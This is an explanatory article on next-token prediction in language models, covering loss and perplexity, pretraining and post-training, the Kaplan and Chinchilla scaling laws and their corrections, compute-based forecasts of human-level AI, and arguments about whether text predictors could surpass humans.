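# Next-token prediction as a route to superintelligence, and the fears about scaling after GPT-4

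## What next-token prediction is and what was claimed for it

Next-token prediction is a way of training a neural network on text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers show the network a passage, have it assign a probability to every token that might come next, and adjust it to give the actual next token a higher probability. After billions of corrections, they have a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

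Between 2020 and 2023, many researchers came to think that next-token prediction alone, with larger networks and more text, might lead to machines more capable than any person. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, others feared, by the same reasoning, that the next few increases in scale would produce something dangerous. How far either view was right depends on what a model learns from prediction and how much of a finished system's ability comes from other kinds of training.

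### How a model predicts

A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for" with four candidates for the next word: "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A real model assigns probabilities to about 100,000 tokens. To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and computes a new list for the next position.

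A language model can answer a question by continuing the passage that contains it. If the passage includes the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and then signals that an answer comes next, a good predictor gives a high probability to "Charles", and once "Charles" is in place, to "Darwin". The network can only do this if it learned the fact in training. Jurafsky and Martin give other examples. Prediction can teach a network some arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2", but it can also teach an association between professors and men from many sentences like "The professor said that he".

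Developers do not individually choose what a model learns from predicting text. The New Atlantis described an early example in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024). In 2017, Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a model to predict the next character in a database of 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that he had also built a state-of-the-art detector of the reviewers' mood. Angry reviews continue differently from happy ones, so telling them apart helped the model predict the next character.

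### Loss and perplexity

In training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.693 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty over all the tokens in a text is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, that the first word is given, and that a model assigns these (invented) probabilities to the rest:

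| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| I really | like | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The average of the last column is 1.386, which is the loss. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 4. A model that gave a probability of 0.25 to each of the three true tokens would have the same loss of 1.386 and the same perplexity of 4, because only the product of the probabilities counts, and in both cases the product is 1/64. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

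loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a set of lecture notes by Noah Smith, describes perplexity as a kind of branching factor and gives its two extremes. A model that was certain of every token and always right would have a perplexity of 1, while one that gave every word in its vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary.

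Real figures for leading models are rare, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. These convert to perplexities of 2.69 and 2.48, which means the typical probability on the true token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40%. The gain per token is small for two models that users found so different, but it compounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a difference of 0.08 per token makes the true text about 3,000 times as probable. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyse the same series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and note that the test text came from OpenAI's own code. Loss in that series began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026.

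Such numbers can be compared only when the models are tested on the same text, cut into tokens in the same way. If another model's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, split "really like chocolate" into six tokens and the model gave the whole phrase the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, though it would be no better at predicting the sentence. Jurafsky and Martin warn of this problem in general, and it may also affect OpenAI's series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures do not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o. Loss also measures prediction, not success at tasks, although Raschka finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

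### Supervised and self-supervised

In supervised learning, a program makes a guess, and the training procedure corrects it against a known answer. Next-token prediction has this form. The known answer at each position is the token that actually appears there, and a method called gradient descent slightly shifts all the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have made that token more probable.

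In most supervised learning, however, people have to provide the answers, for instance by marking thousands of reviews as positive or negative. Next-token prediction doesn't require this, because the answer is the next token of the text. This makes it a form of self-supervised learning, which *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) says differs from supervised learning only in that the labels come from the training data. Self-supervised learning also differs from unsupervised learning, a name that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) reserves for methods such as training each layer of a network to reconstruct its own input.

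Training at very large scale became affordable because next-token prediction needs no human labelling. Xiao and Zhu point out that supervised pretraining needs more labelled data as models grow more complex, which becomes a problem where such data is scarce. A plain text of 1,000 tokens already provides 999 predictions to train on, each with the next token as its answer. Dolma, an open collection of English text that Jurafsky and Martin describe, has three trillion tokens, far more than anyone could pay people to label.

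In next-token training, the model makes each prediction from the true preceding text, even when its earlier guesses were wrong. This practice is called teacher forcing. The model therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes during this stage, although it constantly has to in use.

### What each stage of training adds

Pretraining, the first stage of training, is next-token prediction on a very large body of text. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. According to The New Atlantis, early models of this kind could drift into the tone of a Reddit commenter. Companies therefore train base models further, and all of this later training is called post-training.

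Imitation fine-tuning, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning, usually comes next. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives nearly identical formulas for pretraining and fine-tuning. Both maximise the log-probability of each true token given the tokens before it, but in fine-tuning the loss covers only the response tokens, and the dataset is small and deliberately chosen. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model a way of behaving. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), likewise says that a model's basic capabilities come from pretraining and that fine-tuning adapts them to conversation and particular tasks.

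Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on answers it writes itself, rather than on text where the true next token is known. Each whole answer receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. It aims to maximise the average reward r(x, y) over the answers y that the model produces to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a check that a computer can perform, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests.

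Imitation pulls a model towards answers that people have already written, but reinforcement learning (RL) can also reward new ones. RL can therefore improve a model's abilities as well as its manner, though for some years it was hard to see that it did. The New Atlantis reports that GPT-4's base model scored 90% on a microeconomics exam and the version trained on human feedback scored only 77%, while the two did about equally well across a wide range of tests. The gains in ability became easier to see with verifiable rewards. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025) opens its account of the year with reasoning models and this kind of training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a long RL run in which a model kept improving on a log-linear trend, which means roughly equal gains for each doubling of effort.

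The stages of training also interact. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that the base model with the lowest pretraining loss does not always perform best after further training. Stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, made models better at learning later. A low loss is therefore good evidence about a base model, but it does not determine how good the finished product will be.

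### Three claims about superintelligence

Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. This requires much more than superhuman skill at one task, which DeepMind's program for the board game Go already had, and more than human-level general intelligence. People who say that next-token prediction "leads to" superintelligence may mean any of three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

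The strong claim is that a base model with a low enough loss would be superintelligent with no training beyond pretraining, and a user would need only a suitable prompt. In support, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 interview quoted by The New Atlantis that a model can predict the next token well only if it grasps the "underlying reality" that produced it. The blog post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so human authorship need not limit the model's ability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus held the opposite view in 2023, that these models capture statistics of language but lack the models of the world that understanding requires. Achievements by systems that have been through extensive RL cannot settle the disagreement, because those systems are not the product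 of pretraining alone.

The middle claim is that pretraining plus modest additions is enough. Pachocki (2026) comes close to this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that the many other techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Raschka similarly says that pretraining provides knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

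The word "modest" is ambiguous. It could refer to cost, in which case the claim fails once companies spend as much on RL as on pretraining. It could also mean that the additions only bring out abilities the base model already has, which is harder to check. Mowshowitz objects that a measure of pretraining misses "at least half the picture", and reads OpenAI's figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Alexander describes the same dispute among general readers in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed to fine-tuning and human feedback as reasons why AI systems are more than next-token predictors, and commenters replied that these were only extra layers on a machine that still ran on prediction.

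The weak claim is that pretraining is a necessary foundation, whatever else has to be added. RL can only reinforce good answers that a model sometimes produces, and an untrained network produces noise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, uniform guessing would hit a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so there would be almost nothing to reward. Pretraining makes good answers common enough for RL to reinforce. This is a strong case that RL on language needs pretraining or something like it. But neither this argument nor the fact that today's leading systems all began with pretraining proves that there is no other route to superintelligence.

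The strong and middle claims are about what is sufficient, while the weak claim is about what is necessary, so the three do not form a single scale as their names suggest. If pretraining alone were enough, pretraining with additions would presumably be enough too, but some quite different method might also work. Someone can also think pretraining is necessary and still expect it to fall far short. The scaling hypothesis is that enlarging models, data and compute is enough or nearly enough for general intelligence, which covers both the strong and middle claims without specifying which is true. The formulas that researchers have fitted since 2020 predict only the loss of larger models, not their abilities, so they do not establish any of the three claims.

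The fear that spread in 2023 was that the next increase in scale might be dangerous, whether or not prediction could ever lead to superintelligence. A model could do great harm with a single ability, such as breaking into computer systems, even if it remained worse than people at much else. Developers could not have foreseen such an ability from a forecast of the model's loss, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and a given value does not show which abilities the model has. Even in 2026, when OpenAI published its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, said in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Post-training added to the uncertainty, because developers could keep drawing new abilities out of a base model long after its pretraining ended.

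## 2020 to 2022: the scaling laws and the forecasts drawn from them

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters (weights), the number of tokens it trains on, or the compute used to train it. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend the curve to models that nobody has built yet. OpenAI published influential scaling laws in January 2020 and advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In March 2022 DeepMind corrected this advice, saying that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Forecasters then used DeepMind's formula to estimate when AI would match people.

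Both groups write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A simple approximation connects them:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token in training, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP).

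### OpenAI's laws of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to about 23 billion. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the losses fell along nearly straight lines, which indicates a power law. Under such a law, multiplying the model size by ten always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. The paper gives separate laws for model size, dataset size and compute, each assuming that the other two are not limiting the model's performance.

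| Quantity | Loss | Effect of doubling | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Tokens | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Compute, well divided | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

(In the last row C is in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.)

The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. The design of the network mattered little by comparison. When Kaplan and colleagues fixed the number of parameters and varied the ratio of width to depth over a 40-fold range, the loss changed by only a few percent. The loss on Wikipedia, books and other text from outside the training collection was higher than the loss on text from the collection by a roughly constant amount, so the two fell together.

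They fitted another formula, for how loss falls during training, to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and text. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The way to reach a low loss with the least compute was therefore to train a very large model and stop early, while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the amount of text only as C^0.27, so they wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." With a thousand times more compute, this rule would make the model about 155 times larger but use only 6.5 times as much text.

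Kaplan and colleagues also knew that the laws had to fail somewhere. A pure power law falls towards zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly, so the real loss has to level off above zero. The laws would also eventually contradict each other, because the paper recommended increasing training data so slowly as compute grew that the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They put the crossing point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They speculated that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

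GPT-3 tested the laws well beyond the range of the original experiments. It had over 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and its training used about a third of the compute at the predicted crossing point. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that the loss kept following a power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

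This was good evidence that loss would keep falling smoothly, but not that OpenAI had divided its compute well between model size and training text. All the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens. If that was too little text for the larger ones, their losses could still lie on a smooth curve, but a higher one than necessary. Other developers copied this approach. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

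### DeepMind's correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

- They took a range of model sizes and trained each for four different lengths of time. Then, at 1,500 levels of compute, they picked out the run with the lowest loss and noted its size.
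- They chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the losses for one budget form a valley: small models lack capacity, while large ones see too little text. The bottom of the valley gives the best size.
- They fitted a single formula for loss to the final results of all these runs.

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best amount of text grows as |
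|---|---|---|
| Fixed sizes | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

A developer with a thousand times more compute should make both the model and its training text about 32 times larger. The fixed-size method gives a target of 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for one with 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion. These figures are the origin of the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

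DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm and a slightly different tokenizer. In a smaller, better-controlled experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one about the size Kaplan's rule recommended (4.7 billion parameters) and one about the size their own rule recommended (2.8 billion). The smaller model reached the lower loss.

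The figure of 20 tokens per parameter depends on the quality of the training text. Bi and colleagues found in 2024 that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. The rule also minimises only the compute used in training. Smaller models take less compute to run, so developers now commonly train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, a practice called over-training. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) found that loss remains predictable with over-training. They used small experiments to predict the loss of a run that had 640 tokens per parameter and took 300 times as much compute.

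### The formula and a worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three parts:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because knowing everything about how people write is not enough to be sure of the next word. The term with N is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. More compute can shrink these two terms but not E.

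For GPT-3, N is 1.75 × 10¹¹ and D is 3 × 10¹¹:

size term = 406.4 / (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 406.4 / 6,647 = 0.061

data term = 410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 410.7 / 1,635 = 0.251

loss = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00

The table shows the same calculation for Chinchilla and for two hypothetical models with 10 and 100 times its compute and the same 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
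|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

By Chinchilla's loss formula, four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from its shortage of text. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 640 billion tokens, would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a general formula for the compute that a developer gains by switching from Kaplan's division of compute between parameters and text to Chinchilla's.

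The returns diminish quickly. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers Chinchilla's loss by 0.072, and the second lowers it by 0.051 but requires ten times as much additional compute. Together they halve the gap between the loss and E, from 0.247 to 0.124, and another hundredfold increase would halve it again. The first hundredfold increase lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1, and no amount of compute could lower it below 5.4.

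Small reductions in loss near the floor may still matter a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues offered a thought experiment in which someone adds random tokens to every passage. Every model's loss would rise by the same amount, and the distance from this noise floor would be a better measure of a model than the loss itself. A reader's comment on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* cites evidence from other kinds of data, where generative models that researchers had turned into classifiers kept improving at classification as their loss approached the floor.

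E depends on the text and the tokenizer, so a model can have a loss well below 1.69 on more predictable text, such as computer code. The 2.00 in the table was calculated from the formula for a model of GPT-3's size in DeepMind's setting, not measured on GPT-3.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, the setting that determines how far each correction moves the weights. Developers lower it gradually over a training run, which helps reduce the loss towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, whatever the length of training, and used losses from partway through a run as estimates for shorter runs. The learning rate was still too high at those points, so short runs looked worse than they would have been with a schedule matched to their length.

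*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a difference in how the two teams counted parameters and compute. Every language model has an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N and C because the trends looked cleaner without it, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The choice matters mainly for small models, where the table can hold most of the parameters. By Kaplan's own formulas, a model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has 0.4 million parameters without its embeddings and 7 million with them. The largest model, with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, has 1.47 billion without them and 1.56 billion with them. The larger model is therefore 3,750 times the size of the smaller one by Kaplan's count but only 224 times by Chinchilla's, so the best model size appeared to rise much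 faster with compute under Kaplan's count.

Other training settings also suited large models better than small ones, including the batch size and the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. All of these problems distorted the results most for the smallest models, and extrapolation magnified the error. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used larger models, most above 500 million parameters, but they noticed a slight curve where their method assumed a straight line, and said they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

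### Errors in the Chinchilla formula

The fitted formula had a problem of its own. Its constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, not the 20 that the other two methods supported and that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the paper, reading the size and compute of each model from the position of its dot and the loss from its colour. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got different constants:

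L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

This version recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods. The published constants were wrong because of two mistakes. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which gave a value so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and because D is so large, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%.

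The early stop also explained some suspiciously precise results. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. A lead author at DeepMind confirmed the error.

With the corrected constants, the losses in the worked example become 2.01 for GPT-3, 1.97 for Chinchilla, 1.92 for ten times the compute and 1.89 for a hundred times. These are small changes, but the floor E rises by 0.13, and the gap that remains after the hundredfold increase shrinks from 0.124 to 0.069. The published constants also implied that a model of unlimited size trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's, whereas the corrected ones give it a loss of 1.95, better than Chinchilla's 1.97.

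Researchers have to infer E from how the loss curve bends, because they cannot observe it directly. A curve that falls steeply to a high floor can look just like one that falls gently to a low floor. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, DeepMind's constants before rounding and Epoch's corrected ones both give a loss of 2.53. The two formulas agree almost perfectly where there are many data points and diverge only far beyond that range, where forecasters want to use them.

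Later work has confirmed that the formula is more reliable for deciding how to divide compute than for extrapolating far beyond the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's main results hold despite sizeable errors in the inputs, though additive or systematic errors affect them more. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* (2025) proposes a different formula, Farseer, that fits the data significantly better than Chinchilla's and also extrapolates better. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can change a paper's conclusions, and that most papers do not report enough detail for others to check.

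In *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), Weng, a former vice president for safety research at OpenAI, likewise treats the laws as essentially about how to divide compute between model size and data. She uses a toy simulation to show how tricky they are to fit. She also separates the case where text is effectively unlimited from the case where it runs short. The Chinchilla formula covers only the first case. It treats a token seen for the fourth time as if it were new, and it has no term for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and predicts other text worse. The laws also do not cover a change in the kind of data, a limit that *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) discusses.

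### Why power laws hold

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why loss follows a power law, and admitted that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. Hoffmann and colleagues could partly justify the form of their equation. Known results for simpler networks and for gradient descent suggested that both exponents might be about 0.5. The fitted values of 0.34 and 0.28 were lower, so real models improve more slowly with scale than those results suggest.

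Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate patterns, starting with those that matter most often. If the patterns' frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, then so does the loss from the patterns the model has not yet learned. The total loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model learns each pattern abruptly.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu looks for the cause inside the network. A language model has to represent many more features of text than its width has room for, so the features overlap and interfere. This adds a loss proportional to 1/m, where m is the width. If developers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows as m³, so this loss falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.34 and 0.35 in the two versions of the Chinchilla formula.

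The exponent for data may come from language itself. A set of notes titled *scaling laws* describes 2026 work in which Cagnetta and colleagues derive this exponent from measurable statistics of a text collection, including how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text.

These theories make it less likely that the straight lines are a coincidence, but researchers still fit the lines to data. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that some theoretical work used DeepMind's constants, so a theory that agrees with those constants may have been matched to incorrect values.

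### From loss to a date for human-level AI

Forecasters who use compute to predict when human-level AI will arrive estimate how much training compute it would need, then project when developers will have that much. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra based her estimate of the compute needed mainly on comparisons with the human brain, and her median date was around 2050. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which instead estimates the requirement from the scaling law.

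Their method relies on the fact that the gap between a model's loss and E determines how long a judge needs to tell its writing from a person's. Imagine an ideal judge who knows the probability p of each token in human writing and the probability q that the model would give it. Each token is a piece of evidence, and its weight is ln(p/q). If a person wrote the text, −ln q averages out at the model's loss L, and −ln p averages out at E. So:

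average evidence per token = L − E

A judge who starts at even odds and wants to reach odds of K to 1 has to collect evidence of ln K in total:

tokens needed ≈ ln K / (L − E)

For odds of 99 to 1, ln K is 4.6. With DeepMind's published constants, the judge would need about 19 tokens to reach those odds against Chinchilla, and about 37 against a model trained with a hundred times as much compute. Halving the gap doubles the number of tokens needed.

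Real judges are much worse than this ideal one, so the method multiplies the number of tokens the ideal judge needs by a slowdown factor. Suppose, for illustration, that people need 50 times as many tokens, and that a model counts as human-level once its scientific papers can pass as human for 10,000 tokens. The model would then reach human level when the ideal judge needs 200 tokens, which requires a gap of 0.023. Epoch argued that if a model could write whole papers that no reader could tell from a scientist's, it could do the scientist's intellectual work. Epoch treated the resulting compute as an upper limit, because a model might become just as useful while readers could still recognize its style.

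A developer who kept to 20 tokens per parameter would need about 9 million times Chinchilla's compute to reach that gap under DeepMind's constants, but only about 48,000 times under the corrected ones. Both sets of constants were fitted to the same experiments, yet the resulting estimates differ by a factor of about 180. The dates differ much less: if training compute grew fourfold every year, the larger increase would take 11 or 12 years and the smaller one about 8. Epoch also allowed for algorithmic progress, which would bring the dates forward.

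The forecast depends more on the slowdown factor than on the constants. If people needed 500 times as many tokens as the ideal judge instead of 50, a gap of 0.23 would be enough, and Chinchilla was already close to that in 2022. If they needed only 5 times as many, the gap would have to be 0.0023, which would take hundreds of thousands or even millions of times more compute than the 50-fold case and add roughly a decade to the forecast. The slowdown factor can't be derived from the scaling law and has to be measured in experiments with human judges.

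The calculation also assumes that the formula holds at scales thousands or millions of times beyond any model in DeepMind's study, and that developers can find enough text. Even the smaller of the two increases would require about 300 trillion tokens.

Because of teacher forcing, the loss measures how well the model predicts human-written text, but in practice a judge would be reading text the model wrote. A low loss does not guarantee that the average evidence per token in the model's text is small.

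Finally, the inference from passing as human to doing human work is plausible for writing that contains all of the relevant thinking, but weaker for a scientific paper, which leaves out the failed experiments and much of the reasoning behind it. Loss is also an uncertain guide to particular skills. Gadre and colleagues could predict a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, but found single tasks much harder to predict. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others.

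## 2020 to 2023: the argument that a predictor of human text could surpass humans

Scaling laws forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do. Between 2020 and 2023, several writers tried to work that out by reasoning about the task of predicting text. They argued that because people write about the world and put their thinking into words, a model that keeps getting better at predicting their text should learn about both the world and thinking. They also argued that nothing in the task limits the model to human ability. The essayist Gwern Branwen made this case after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and the pseudonymous researcher janus developed it in 2022. Ilya Sutskever and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave their own versions in the spring of 2023.

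Proponents were right that predicting text perfectly would take far more than human ability. But training may not bring a model anywhere near perfect prediction, and users may not be able to get superhuman answers from a model that came close. Most objections concern one of these two possibilities.

### Prediction and compression

Anyone with a good predictor of text can use it to compress text. Arithmetic coding stores each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave that token. The receiver runs the same predictor to recover the text. In the earlier example, "I really like chocolate", the last three words have probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, so they take 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 bits. At the usual 8 bits per character, the 21 characters in those words and the spaces between them take 168 bits. The size of the compressed text is the total loss converted into bits,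 so a model with a lower loss is a better compressor, if the size of the model itself is left out.

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) explains why compression might lead to understanding. Suppose the training text contains many sums. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and a network could memorize some of the answers. Memorizing is easy to learn, so it lowers the loss fastest early in training. But the rule for addition takes up much less space than 810,000 answers, and it works for sums the network has never seen. With enough varied examples, the simplest way to predict the sums well is to do arithmetic. Branwen expected the same to happen with logic, cause and effect, and other people's motives, all of which leave regularities in what people write.

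### Branwen's scaling hypothesis

Branwen called his position the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a type of network that works at any size, they can train larger ones on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on everything in the data. He contrasted this with a weaker view, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one and scale each.

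He described what a model learns from text as a descent through levels of loss, measured in bits per character:

| Loss | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all characters are equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
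| 1 to 2 | Text that sounds human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Prediction as good as a person's |

Reductions in a model's loss become smaller and harder to achieve as the model improves. If one model guesses at random between "he" and "she" and another always picks the right pronoun, their losses differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. Worse mistakes, such as having a character die and then speak ten sentences later, add even less to the average loss because they are rarer. Branwen concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that most of what we call intelligence lies in the final small reductions in loss. He argued that a model that predicted every text as well as a person does could replace people in any job that consists of writing.

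Human performance at next-token prediction turned out to be a poor benchmark for this argument. The benchmark goes back to experiments by Claude Shannon in 1951, in which people guessed the next letter of a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in web pages. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant, and people who practised for about five hours did not improve much. In a second experiment, which estimated people's perplexity from their bets on pairs of tokens, they also did worse than small models. Unfamiliar tokens may have put people at a disadvantage, since the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

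Models therefore passed people at average prediction long before they could do most people's jobs. A rough conversion supports this, since at about four characters per token, the loss of 1.94 that DeepMind's formula gives for Chinchilla is 0.7 bits per character. Branwen's claim still holds in a narrow sense, because he required the model to match people on every text, and an average can hide large failures. Knowing how common each rare surname is improves a model's average a great deal, which can outweigh many errors of reasoning. No particular value of the average loss therefore marks human-level intelligence.

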